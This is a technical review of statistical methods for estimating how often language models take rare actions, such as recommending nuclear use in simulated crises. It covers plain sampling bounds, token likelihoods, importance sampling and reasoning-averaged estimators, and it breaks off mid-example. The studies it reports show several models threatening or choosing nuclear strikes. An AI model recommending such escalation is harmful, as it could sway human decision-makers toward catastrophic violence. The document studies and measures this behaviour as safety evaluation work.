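# Estimating how often a language model takes a rare action: token likelihoods, importance sampling and rare-event simulation

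## The quantity to be estimated and why counting fails for rare actions

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question or a description of a situation, it builds an answer piece by piece, usually picking each piece partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers. Researchers have placed such models in simulated military crises, and some of the answers recommend using nuclear weapons. The quantity to be estimated is the probability that a particular model does this. When that probability is small, estimating it by running the simulation and counting takes a very large number of runs. Better methods come mostly from rare-event simulation, a branch of statistics developed to study other unlikely disasters. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives the failure of an insurance company and an electrical blackout as examples.

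The rate matters even where people make the final decision. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use. But Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, point out that models can still influence which assessments and options those humans see. In their tests, eight models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers to escalation scenarios. Suppose a planning staff uses a model to draft courses of action. If one draft in a thousand includes a nuclear strike, the staff will probably see one in exercises and can decide beforehand how to treat it. If the rate is one in a million, they may not see one until a real crisis. Knowing the rate also lets a ministry compare two models before buying one, or check whether an update has raised it. The rate doesn't measure how far a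 recommendation would sway the people who read it, which is probably harder to estimate.

### From next-token probabilities to whole responses

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates one step with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network gives "all" a score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program draws one token with those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step on the longer text until it draws a token that marks the end.

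The probability of a whole response is therefore a product. Write x for the scenario, meaning the full prompt that describes the crisis, the model's role and the choices open to it, and y for a response made of tokens y₁ to y_L. Then

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_L₋₁)

Each factor is a token likelihood, the probability of a token given everything before it. The product for a long response is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so software usually adds the logarithms of the factors instead.

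A setting called temperature changes these probabilities. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax, so lowering the temperature makes the leading token more likely. In the four-word example, "all" rises from 0.44 at temperature 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. More importantly here, "that", at the other end of the list, falls from 0.08 to 0.02 and then to about four in a hundred million. Temperature alone can turn an ordinary output into a very rare one, so a rate applies to a model together with its sampling settings, and "target model" will mean that combination. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled one model on one prompt and saw no harmful responses at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0.

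In the limit of low temperature, output is greedy, meaning that the program always takes the most probable token. A greedy model gives the same response every time, so for a fixed scenario the event either always happens or never does. Evaluators who look only at greedy output can miss many events that occur under sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully under greedy output, but gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them when they sampled 10,000 responses per request at temperature 1. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

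### The event, and three probabilities that people confuse

The event is a precisely defined outcome, such as "the final answer recommends nuclear use", and a judge (a rule, a trained classifier or another model) decides whether a given response qualifies. A low-probability estimate is therefore always an estimate of how often the judge returns "yes", and it depends on both the event's definition and the judge's errors. Jensen and colleagues gave their models five options in escalation scenarios, and their headline rate combines nuclear threats with nuclear use, which is a different event from recommending use. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would mark about 63% of safe requests as having produced harm if each request were sampled 10,000 times. Errors of this kind could account for some of the rise that Angell and colleagues found.

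Let A(y) be 1 if the judge counts response y as the event and 0 otherwise. The probability of the event in scenario x is the sum, over all possible responses, of their probabilities times A(y):

p(x) = Σ P(y | x) A(y)

Each term in this sum is easy to compute for a model whose token likelihoods are available, but there are too many terms to add up. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, note that GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by present standards, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and so about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs. Computing the likelihood of a single response that recommends a strike doesn't help much either, because the same recommendation can be worded in an enormous number of ways, each extremely improbable on its own.

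The quantity p(x) holds every word of the prompt constant. Often people want something broader: how frequently the model recommends nuclear use across the crises it might face. That is an average over a scenario distribution D, a stated set of probabilities with which scenarios occur:

p(D) = Σ D(x) p(x)

The average has no meaning without the weights D(x). Jensen and colleagues weight their 76 escalation scenarios equally, which is a reasonable convention for a benchmark but not a forecast of which crises will happen. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies an average of this kind for a model that decodes greedily, so all the randomness comes from the input.

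Two models can take a rare action at the same average rate but behave very differently. Suppose that, across a thousand equally likely scenarios, one model recommends nuclear use 1% of the time in a single scenario and never in the others, while another recommends it once in 100,000 runs in every scenario. Both average one in 100,000. If the scenario where the first model recommends nuclear use made up a tenth of all cases instead, that model's average would rise to one in a thousand, while the second model's would not change.

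The chance of at least one event in n uses is different again. If the uses are independent and each has probability p, it equals

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When np is well below 1, the probability of at least one event in n queries is close to np, the expected number of events. As np grows, the probability falls further below it. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, which produces one harmful output per day on average. They write the two quantities as roughly equal, but the chance of at least one harmful output on a given day is only about 63%, because some days have two or three and others have none.

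That formula depends on the uses being independent. In the earlier example, one scenario in a thousand is dangerous and the model's average rate is one in 100,000. Over 100,000 uses, each in a freshly drawn scenario, the chance of at least one nuclear recommendation is 63%. If a staff instead consults the model 100,000 times about a single crisis, the average rate is the same but the chance is about 0.1%. The recommendation is practically certain to appear if that crisis is the dangerous kind, and never appears otherwise.

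Which of these probabilities to estimate depends on the decision being made. A developer repairing a known failure needs p(x), while a buyer comparing models needs an average. ARC is concerned with behaviour so catastrophic that even one occurrence in deployment is unacceptable, so the relevant quantity is the probability of at least one occurrence in n uses. This can be high for large n even when p is tiny. Yang and colleagues observe that with a billion people running agents, a one-in-a-billion failure could still happen many times.

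### What plain sampling costs

The obvious method is to run the target model N times and report the fraction of runs in which the event occurs. This is naive Monte Carlo, called "plain sampling" here. We can compare it with other methods by their bias, variance and relative error. An estimator is unbiased if its average result over many repetitions of the whole procedure equals the true probability. Its variance is the average squared distance of the result from its mean. For an unbiased estimator, the relative error is the square root of the variance divided by the true probability, so a relative error of 10% means that results are typically within about 10% of the true value.

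Plain sampling is unbiased, meaning its estimates average to the true rate over many repetitions. But if the action is rare and the runs are too few, every individual estimate will be far from that rate. Suppose the true rate is one in a million and an evaluator makes 1,000 runs. In about 999 repetitions out of 1,000, the evaluator will never see the action and will estimate a rate of zero. In the remaining one, the estimate will be one in a thousand, which is 1,000 times too high.

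The cost follows from the variance. Each run contributes 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and such a variable has variance p(1 − p). Averaging N independent runs divides this by N. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives

relative error = √((1 − p) / (Np)) ≈ 1 / √(Np) for small p

A relative error of 10% therefore needs N of about 100/p, which means the expected number of events, Np, must be roughly 100 however rare the action is. At p = 0.00001, that takes ten million runs. At a cent per run, they would cost $100,000 for one scenario and one model at one temperature. Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 responses in their entire study. If they had used them all on a single prompt with a true rate of 0.00001, they could have expected about four events and a relative error of around 50%.

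Whether plain sampling is feasible depends on how much compute each run takes. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, call it infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Yet ARC used plain sampling to obtain its reference values in that range, on transformers of one to four layers that produced a single token per run. A crisis simulation with a large model, long reasoning and many turns takes far more compute per run.

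Often the count is simply zero, and then the formula for relative error is no use because it needs p. One can still put a ceiling on the rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of N runs without a single event is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the exact one-sided 95% upper bound:

p_upper = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this ceiling for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect. For large N it is very nearly 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that surgeons who report no complications use 3/N when the series has more than 30 patients. A two-sided 95% interval splits the 5% between its two ends, which raises the ceiling to about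 3.7/N. Nazeri and colleagues use two-sided 99% intervals, which raise it to about 5.3/N.

The ceiling is high when N is small. Jensen and colleagues asked each prompt five times, which is sensible for comparing models across thousands of prompts. But five answers without nuclear use are still consistent with a rate as high as 45% for that prompt. The approximation 3/N would give 60%, because it is accurate only for larger samples. A thousand runs without nuclear use lower the ceiling to 0.3%.

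| True rate p | Runs for 10% relative error | Event-free runs for a 95% ceiling at p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion | 3 billion |

About 3,000 runs are enough to distinguish a model that recommends nuclear use once in a thousand times from one that does so once in a million, if those are the only two possibilities. They are too few to distinguish one in 100,000 from one in a million, or either from never. An upper bound on the rate applies only to the distribution that produced the runs. If the model never recommends nuclear use in a thousand runs, each in a different scenario, those runs limit the average rate across the scenarios, but the rate in any single scenario could still be almost anything.

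### Sampling from a different distribution

Importance sampling gets around the wait for rare events by drawing samples from a proposal Q, a different distribution that produces the event more often, and then correcting for the distortion. Write P for the original distribution and p for the probability of the event under it. Then

p = Σ P(y) A(y)

= Σ Q(y) × (P(y) / Q(y)) × A(y)

= the average of w(y) A(y) over samples y from Q, where w(y) = P(y) / Q(y)

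The ratio w(y) is the importance weight. We draw N samples from Q, add up the weights of those in which the event occurs, and divide by N. y can be a response, a scenario or a complete multi-turn simulation, as long as we can compute both probabilities for it.

The estimate is unbiased if Q(y) is above zero wherever P(y) A(y) is, which is called the support condition. This means the proposal must be able to produce every event sample that the original can. Angell and colleagues state a stricter version that covers every response the original can produce, whether or not it is an event, but Owen's proof shows that covering the event samples is enough. If the condition fails, the estimate is too low on average, and the bias can't be detected from the samples. For example, a proposal that could recommend a strike only in its opening sentence would miss every response that recommends one only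 after three paragraphs of argument.

Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose the true rate is 0.00001 and the proposal makes every event response 50,000 times more probable. Half of its samples are then events, each with weight 1/50,000, and a hundred samples achieve the 10% relative error for which plain sampling needs ten million. Real proposals raise the probability of some event responses far more than others, and the others are drawn rarely and carry huge weights. Owen warns that a badly chosen proposal can give the estimate infinite variance. A proposal can also meet the support condition and still produce no events in any practical number of draws. Parulekar and Liu report that this often happens when importance sampling over inputs is used for the rarest outputs, and the estimate is then zero.

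## What repeated runs of crisis simulations have measured

Early crisis simulations with language models mostly tested whether the models would escalate at all. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model govern eight fictional nations for 14 turns. On each turn, each copy chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten simulations for each combination of five models and three opening situations. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never took a nuclear action. In the opening without a conflict, nuclear actions made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions, 0.20% of Llama-2-Chat's, and 7% of those taken by GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training.

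These are shares of all actions, so they don't measure how likely a run is to include a nuclear action. Llama-2-Chat averaged 0.4 nuclear actions per simulation, or four across the ten simulations. The share of runs with at least one nuclear action could be anywhere from 10%, if a single simulation produced all four, to 40%, if four different simulations produced one each.

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to advise a US president during a crisis over Taiwan, without giving them a list of actions to choose from. They drew 20 responses in each of 20 simulations per model and scored how much each pair of responses differed in meaning. All five models gave substantially different advice from one run to the next. The score measures inconsistency, and estimating a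 rate from the same responses would require defining an event and having a judge decide which responses contain it.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues is by far the largest of these studies. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 base scenarios, which are short templates with blanks. Of these, 76 are about escalation and 25 each are about arms control, proliferation and non-proliferation. In one scenario, an adversary's conventional strikes have cut a state's nuclear capacity by half. The researchers filled the blanks with real states and made three versions of each escalation prompt. One was plain, and the other two added a sentence calling the situation a threat to national survival, followed by a mention of either a strategic or a tactical nuclear strike. This produced 9,514 prompts, 5,916 of them about escalation. Eight models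 answered every prompt five times at temperature 1, so each gave about 29,580 escalation answers.

In the example above, the model could advise the state to hold back, threaten heavier conventional strikes, begin a conventional offensive, threaten nuclear use, or launch a nuclear first strike. A program shuffled the options on every run. The model wrote a short rationale and then the letter of its chosen option. A text-matching rule extracted the letter, and the researchers read the fewer than 1% of responses that the rule couldn't handle. This format avoids most of the difficulty of judging free text.

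Nuclear threats account for nearly all of the headline rate of 8% to 23%, and nuclear use accounts for the rest. The first two columns below give each as a share of a model's valid escalation answers, with every base scenario weighted equally. The last two columns give shares of prompts.

| Model | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | All five runs agree | Runs mix nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
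| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.86% | 0 | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.57% | 0.75% | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.67% | 0.65% | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.30% | 1.93% | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 21.89% | 0.98% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.10% | under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.95% | 0.74% | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.63% | 0.89% | 37% | 27% |

The choice of event can reverse a comparison between models. On the combined rate, GPT-5.2 looks more dangerous than Gemini, at 15.1% against 13.2%. But Gemini recommended nuclear use in nearly 2% of its answers, and GPT-5.2 almost never did. GPT-5.2's nuclear rate probably comes from a handful of answers, so even a few errors could distort it. For example, if a model argued for one option and then wrote the wrong letter, that letter would sometimes stand for a nuclear strike, because the options were shuffled. Someone would have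 to read those answers to know whether they were real recommendations or errors.

Across all models, the five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts. In 24% of cases, a model's five answers to the same prompt included both nuclear and non-nuclear options, and in 11% they ranged from no escalation to a nuclear threat or strike. Prompts that drew both nuclear and non-nuclear answers from DeepSeek accounted for 78% of its nuclear answers. So for many prompts the probability of a nuclear answer is well away from both zero and one, and a single run can easily mislead. Some of the disagreement may come from reshuffling the options for each run. That effect is probably small on average, since each of the five positions received between 16.5% and 22.7% of the answers, where 20% would mean no preference for position.

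The pooled rate also combines prompts with very different rates. Across the eight models, the combined nuclear rate averaged 31% when North Korea was the state asking for advice and 10% when it was the United States. For GLM, the rates were 55% and 13%. The added sentences about survival and nuclear strikes had less effect, raising a model's rate by at most 8 percentage points. A different mix of countries would therefore have produced a different pooled rate, even with the same models and plots.

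It is unclear how well these rates carry over to free-text advice, because a fixed list of options makes answers easy to count but forces a choice the model might not otherwise have made. Jensen and colleagues reran a small sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, and models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. In those cases they usually proposed a combination of measures, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

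### The same model in a different simulation

In another study, GPT-5.2 nearly always launched a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed nation in the tenth and last round of a contest over a resource. The first nine rounds were the same in every run. The model picked a pressure level from 0 to 10, where 10 meant a nuclear launch. Launching won the game immediately, and the opponent had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In the prompt, the nation's leaders expected to win, and there was no mention of civilians or ethics.

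Touchent used three divisions of the resource and four languages, with 30 runs for each combination. Launch rates ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-5.2 launched in 93% to 100% of runs in every combination, more than 9,000 times its rate of nuclear use in the benchmark. The two studies differ in so many ways (the stakes, the action list, the lack of retaliation, the instruction to win) that we can't tell which difference matters most. Neither figure is a general rate at which GPT-5.2 recommends nuclear use.

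Small changes in wording can also have a large effect on the launch rate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Adding an instruction to do all its analysis in English raised the rate for the English prompt to 93%.

### Chosen and reached outcomes in multi-turn games

In a simulation with many turns, the event needs a more careful definition because the final outcome depends on more than the target model. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games were open-ended with a cap of 40 turns, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. On each turn, each player assessed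 the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

The 30 available actions formed a ladder from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, but Payne assigned each one a numerical score. Nuclear signalling starts at 125, a limited nuclear strike is 450, a threat against major cities is 850, a final warning is 950, and a nuclear attack on the capital and population centres is 1000. The table converts the published percentages into counts. Each model has 14 records because a game against its own copy produces two records.

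| Model | Reached 125 or more | Reached 450 or more | Reached 850 or more | Reached 1000 | Chose 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Payne labels the column for 450 and above "tactical use", but it also includes the threats at 850 and 950. A model that threatened cities without ever firing a weapon would count as having used one. The column is therefore an upper limit on actual use, and Claude may have used nuclear weapons in fewer than 86% of games.

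The last two columns differ because of accidents. Whenever a player picked an action at 125 or above, the simulator had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three rungs higher, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation. GPT-5.2 chose the final warning at 950 in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign at 725 in another, and both times the simulator raised the action to full nuclear war at 1000. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war, by the fourth turn of a game whose prompt warned of an imminent enemy first strike. Several footnotes in Payne's paper describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen 1000, which contradicts the main text.

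For a single turn, the relation between the two events is

P(reach 1000) = P(choose 1000) + Σ P(choose a) × P(simulator raises a to 1000)

where the sum runs over all the lower actions a. Suppose a model would never choose full nuclear war but does issue the final warning. Any accident from 950 leads to 1000, so that turn has a 5% to 15% chance of ending in full nuclear war. The rate of reaching it then depends heavily on numbers that the designer of the game picked.

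Someone deciding whether to use a model as an adviser would want to know how often it chooses the action. How often the outcome occurs matters for judging a whole command system, but only if the accident probabilities are realistic. Recording the model's choices serves both purposes. The designer knows the accident probabilities, so an evaluator can calculate the immediate contribution of accidents from the recorded choices without waiting for accidents to happen.

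Even the chosen rate depends on more than the target model. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and both players reacted to the consequences on later turns. The rate also depends on the opponent and on whether the game has a deadline. GPT-5.2 reached 450 or more in one of its six open-ended records and in all eight records with a deadline.

### What the counts can exclude

By the formula given earlier, the 95% upper bound on the rate for a prompt is 45% after zero events in five runs and 0.3% after zero in 1,000. The studies of single situations have bounds between these. Touchent saw no launches in 30 runs, so the true rate could still be as high as 9.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 never reached full nuclear war in Payne's games, but the upper bound from 14 records is 19%, even if we treat them as independent repetitions of one situation.

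Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in 29,580 benchmark answers, which is much stronger evidence, but only about the prompts in the benchmark. If the runs are independent and every answer counts equally, its average rate over those prompts is below about 0.01% with 95% confidence, even if the rate varies from prompt to prompt. But this average does not tightly limit the rate on any one prompt, and each prompt was run only five times. A single prompt with a rate of 45% would add less than 0.008 percentage points to the average over 5,916 prompts.

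The evidence about other crises is weaker still, because the answers come from only 76 base scenarios. On average, about 389 of a model's answers share the same plot. Suppose a model recommends nuclear use only in crises with a particular feature, and 2% of crises have it. A random sample of 76 crises would have a 22% chance of including none with that feature. The evaluator could then run each one a million times without seeing a nuclear recommendation. Although more runs give better estimates for the crises already in the test, they can't show whether the test has missed the dangerous kind.

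The usual way to express this is an effective sample size:

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of answers, m is the number per base scenario (assumed equal), and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same base scenario. With an illustrative ρ of 0.2, 29,580 answers in groups of 389 would be equivalent to about 376 independent answers for estimating the average over a wider population of crises, and with a ρ of 1, they would be equivalent to 76. Jensen and colleagues account for this correlation by averaging within each base scenario first and by resampling whole base scenarios to get their confidence intervals.

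If the 76 crises had been drawn independently, zero events would put the 95% upper bound on the share of crises in which the model would recommend nuclear use every time at 3.9%. That is almost 400 times the bound for the benchmark's own prompts. The data don't fully support even 3.9%, because experts wrote the scenarios to be informative and did not draw them from a known distribution.

Ignoring the weighting, Gemini's 1.93% corresponds to roughly 570 answers recommending nuclear use, and GLM's 0.98% to roughly 290. For these prompts, sampling error is then only around 4% to 6% of each rate. We can therefore be confident from counting alone that Gemini recommended nuclear use about twice as often as GLM on this benchmark, and a more complex estimator would add little.

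Counting soon stops being useful below that. If GPT-5.2's rate rests on a single answer, a true rate of one in 200,000 would produce at least one such answer about 14% of the time, so the data can't distinguish that rate from one in 20,000. Claude's count of zero fits a true rate of one in a million as well as a true rate of zero. Measuring rates for individual prompts is impractical even when the action isn't especially rare. Measuring a 1% rate to within 10% takes about 10,000 runs, so doing it for every escalation prompt would take about 59 million answers per model.

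None of the studies reviewed here used token likelihoods or importance sampling. Those that report a rate calculated it by counting sampled choices. Likelihoods would be natural to try on the benchmark, since five of its eight models have downloadable weights and every answer ends in a single letter. However, the model writes its rationale before the letter, which complicates the calculation.

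## Reading an action's probability from token likelihoods

A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary before one is sampled, but counting how often an action occurs uses only the sampled token. Reading the probabilities directly can reveal the rate of a rare action without waiting for the action to occur. How well this works depends mainly on how much the model writes before its answer.

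### Menus with a one-letter answer

Suppose a model must reply with one letter from a menu, as in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, but without writing a rationale first. One forward pass (a single run of the network over the prompt) gives the probability of every possible next token, including the letter for nuclear use. Reading a tiny probability takes no more computation than reading a large one. If one letter has nearly all the probability and the nuclear letter's score is 14 lower, the nuclear letter's probability is about e⁻¹⁴, or eight in ten million. Plain sampling would need about 120 million samples to estimate that probability to within 10%.

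The benchmark's five shuffled options have 120 possible orders, so averaging 120 forward passes would give the exact rate under random shuffling.

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, used this approach to study how models choose a "random" whole number between 1 and N. The probability of each number n is

P(n) = Σ P(spelling | prompt) × P(stop | prompt, spelling)

where the sum runs over the ways of writing n as tokens. The last factor is the probability that the reply ends there. Without it, a reply of "17" could also count as a reply of "1", because it begins with the same digit. For numbers up to 100, the calculation took at most 200 short forward passes. As a check, Ansari also drew 5,000 ordinary replies from one small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Among valid replies, the most common number had a calculated probability of 0.579 and a sampled frequency of 0.587.

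But only about 15% of that model's replies were valid, meaning a bare number in the right range. Many of the others opened with a word such as "Sure". This matters a great deal for rare actions. Let P(E) be the probability that the reply is just the letter for nuclear use, and let M be the total probability of all the valid one-letter replies. If the judge would also count a longer reply that recommends a strike, then

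P(E) ≤ p(x) ≤ P(E) + (1 − M)

Suppose P(E) is one in a million and M is 0.999. The true rate could be anything from one in a million to about one in a thousand, because the remaining 0.001 of probability belongs to other replies, which may also count as the event. P(E) is the exact rate only if the event is defined as the bare letter. Otherwise, the leftover probability has to be well below the rate being measured, or the evaluator has to find out what the other replies contain.

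### Other spellings and wordings

Even a single letter can correspond to several tokens, such as "E", "e" and "E" with a space in front. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes many cases in which adding the probabilities of equivalent tokens changed a model's top answer. A capital "B" can be the most probable single token even when the two forms of "A" are more probable combined. The sum has to use probabilities rather than their logarithms, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

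Longer texts have a similar problem, because different sequences of tokens can produce the same characters. Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, give the example of "sampler", which a tokenizer might normally split into "sam" and "pler", but which a model could also produce as "sa", "mp" and "ler". The probability of the text is the sum over all such splits. Their number grows exponentially with the length of the text, and computing the sum exactly is NP-hard, so no fast exact method is known for long texts. Softmax gives every split some probability, usually a small one (*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, 2025), so summing over only some of the splits gives a lower bound, which rises towards the true value as more are added. For a fixed text, the bound is probably close to the true value if it includes the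 standard split, since Pohl and colleagues found that this split holds most of the probability.

Different wordings leave a much larger gap, because an evaluator can list only a few of the ways to recommend a strike. The total probability of the listed replies is a lower bound on the rate of the action, and we can't tell from the calculation how far it is below the true rate.

The lower bound holds only for complete replies, because an opening phrase can be more likely than the recommendation itself. For example, "launch a nuclear strike" might continue "and you will lose the war". Including the stop factor fixes this and prevents double counting when one listed reply is the beginning of another. Despite these limits, the likelihood of one fixed string can be a useful proxy for forecasting how risk grows with the number of queries.

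### When the first token is not the answer

A common shortcut is to treat the option letter with the highest first-token probability as the model's choice. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared this choice with the answers that six chat models wrote. On survey questions, the two differed up to 66% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and about 13% for the largest. Some replies began with "Sure", and others were refusals. The smallest model refused every question in an exam subject on moral scenarios, although the first-token method can still produce a letter for each. Similar refusals seem likely with nuclear prompts.

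A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found that first-token readings disagreed with written answers at rates from 10% for Mistral-7B to 57% for Gemma-7B, which usually began its replies by repeating the word "Answer". Where disagreement was high, the written answers were also less affected by reordering the options than the first-token readings were.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme version of the problem in newer models. The prompt quoted an exam question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of 100 readers would get the question right, with five permitted answers from 10 to 90. Three Qwen3 models nearly always began by answering the quoted question instead. For Qwen3-4B, the five permitted numbers had a median total probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ as the first token.

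Evaluators often divide each option's probability by the total for the permitted options, which hides this failure. Suppose the letter for nuclear use has a probability of 10⁻¹² and all five letters together have 10⁻¹¹. Dividing gives a 10% rate of nuclear use, although the model would almost never reply with any of the five letters. A crisis prompt that quotes a briefing or a questionnaire with its own instructions could easily cause the same error.

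One fix is prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the opening of the reply and reads the probabilities of what comes next. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, proposed it for replies with preambles and for replies such as "A possible answer could be C", where the opening "A" is a valid option but not the one chosen. When Guo and colleagues prefilled the words "Out of 100 such readers, about", the median probability of the permitted answers rose above one half in all nine models they tested, and above 0.999 in the three Qwen3 models. Those three models' forecasts also became somewhat informative. The chance that a case the reader got right scored higher than one the reader got wrong rose from 49%, no better than guessing, to 62%.

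If a model will run without the prefilled words, a probability read after them is the action's rate only among replies that happen to start that way, which could be far from the overall rate. Prefilling can also fail outright. In Ansari's tests, Mistral-7B often gave high probability to a valid digit after the prefilled words but almost never ended its reply after that digit.

Guo and colleagues recommend that, before trusting such a score, the evaluator measure the total probability of the permitted answers, check which token is most probable, and read what the model writes when left to continue. The options must also begin with different tokens. In Phi-3, one of the models they tested, all five numbers began with the same token, so the first token's probability couldn't distinguish them.

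### Averaging over sampled rationales

In the nuclear benchmark the letter comes after a short rationale, and many current models reason at length before they answer. In both cases, the first token's probabilities don't give the probability of the answer. With its default settings, Qwen3-0.6B has a probability of 0.99965 of starting with the marker that opens its reasoning, and Ansari found that valid numbers had a total probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ at that position. Ansari switched the reasoning off so that the answer could be read from the first token, but the result then applies to the model without reasoning, which is a different target.

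Let z be a rationale, meaning everything the model writes before the answer letter, and let q(z) be the probability of the nuclear letter straight after it. The total probability of the action is

p(x) = Σ P(z | x) q(z)

with the sum over all possible rationales. Jensen and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together, so there are far too many rationales to list. But the sum is an average, and an evaluator can estimate an average from samples. The evaluator draws N rationales from the target model in the ordinary way, reads q after each one, and computes

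p̂ = (q(z₁) + q(z₂) + … + q(z_N)) / N

This estimate is unbiased because each rationale z is sampled with probability P(z | x), so the expected value of one reading, or of the average of N readings, is exactly the sum above. Rationales that never reach an answer have to be included in the average as zeros, because dropping them would give the rate among completed answers instead. For example, just over 200 of GLM's benchmark responses contained neither a valid answer nor a refusal.

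The estimate is also never noisier than counting with the same number of runs. Let A be 1 if the letter that the model draws is the nuclear one and 0 otherwise. The law of total variance splits the variance of A into two parts:

Var(A) = Var(q(z)) + E[q(z)(1 − q(z))]

Var(A) has two parts, one from which rationale the model wrote and one from the random draw of the letter after it. The second part can't be negative, so Var(q(z)) is at most Var(A). Dividing both by N shows that the averaging method's variance is no higher than that of counting. Averaging removes the noise from the draw by using the letter's probability instead.

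Statisticians call this Rao–Blackwellization. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) applies the same rule to estimating KL divergence. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) uses the same argument to show that, in training, rewarding a model by the probability of the correct answer after its reasoning is no noisier than rewarding it by the answer it samples. The improvement requires almost no extra computation, because the program must compute the letter's probability anyway to draw a letter.

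How large the improvement is depends on how undecided the rationales leave the answer. By Bayes' rule, which *RAVR* (2025) writes out for reasoning models, a run that ended in the action had rationale z with probability P(z | x) q(z) / p(x). Let q* be the average of q(z) over such runs. Then the average of q(z)² over all runs is p × q*, and it follows that

Var(q(z)) / Var(A) = (q* − p) / (1 − p)

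For a rare action this is close to q*. If the runs that end in a nuclear recommendation typically had only a 2% chance of doing so once the rationale was complete, the averaging method needs about a fiftieth as many samples as counting. If the rationale already contained the decision to strike and the letter followed with probability 0.98, the method saves about 2% of the samples.

The second case seems more likely for models that reason at length, since the reasoning usually reaches a conclusion before the answer. None of the studies reviewed here measured q* for nuclear recommendations. If a model's weights are downloadable and the full text of its reasoning was saved, an evaluator could estimate q* with fairly little computation by reading the probability of the chosen letter in each nuclear answer already collected. Reading the probability earlier, before the reasoning reaches a conclusion,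 doesn't avoid the problem, because the evaluator would then have to sum over everything the model might write between that point and the answer.

A small example shows how fragile the average can be. Suppose 200 rationales produce 199 readings of 0.000001 and one of 0.02. The estimate is

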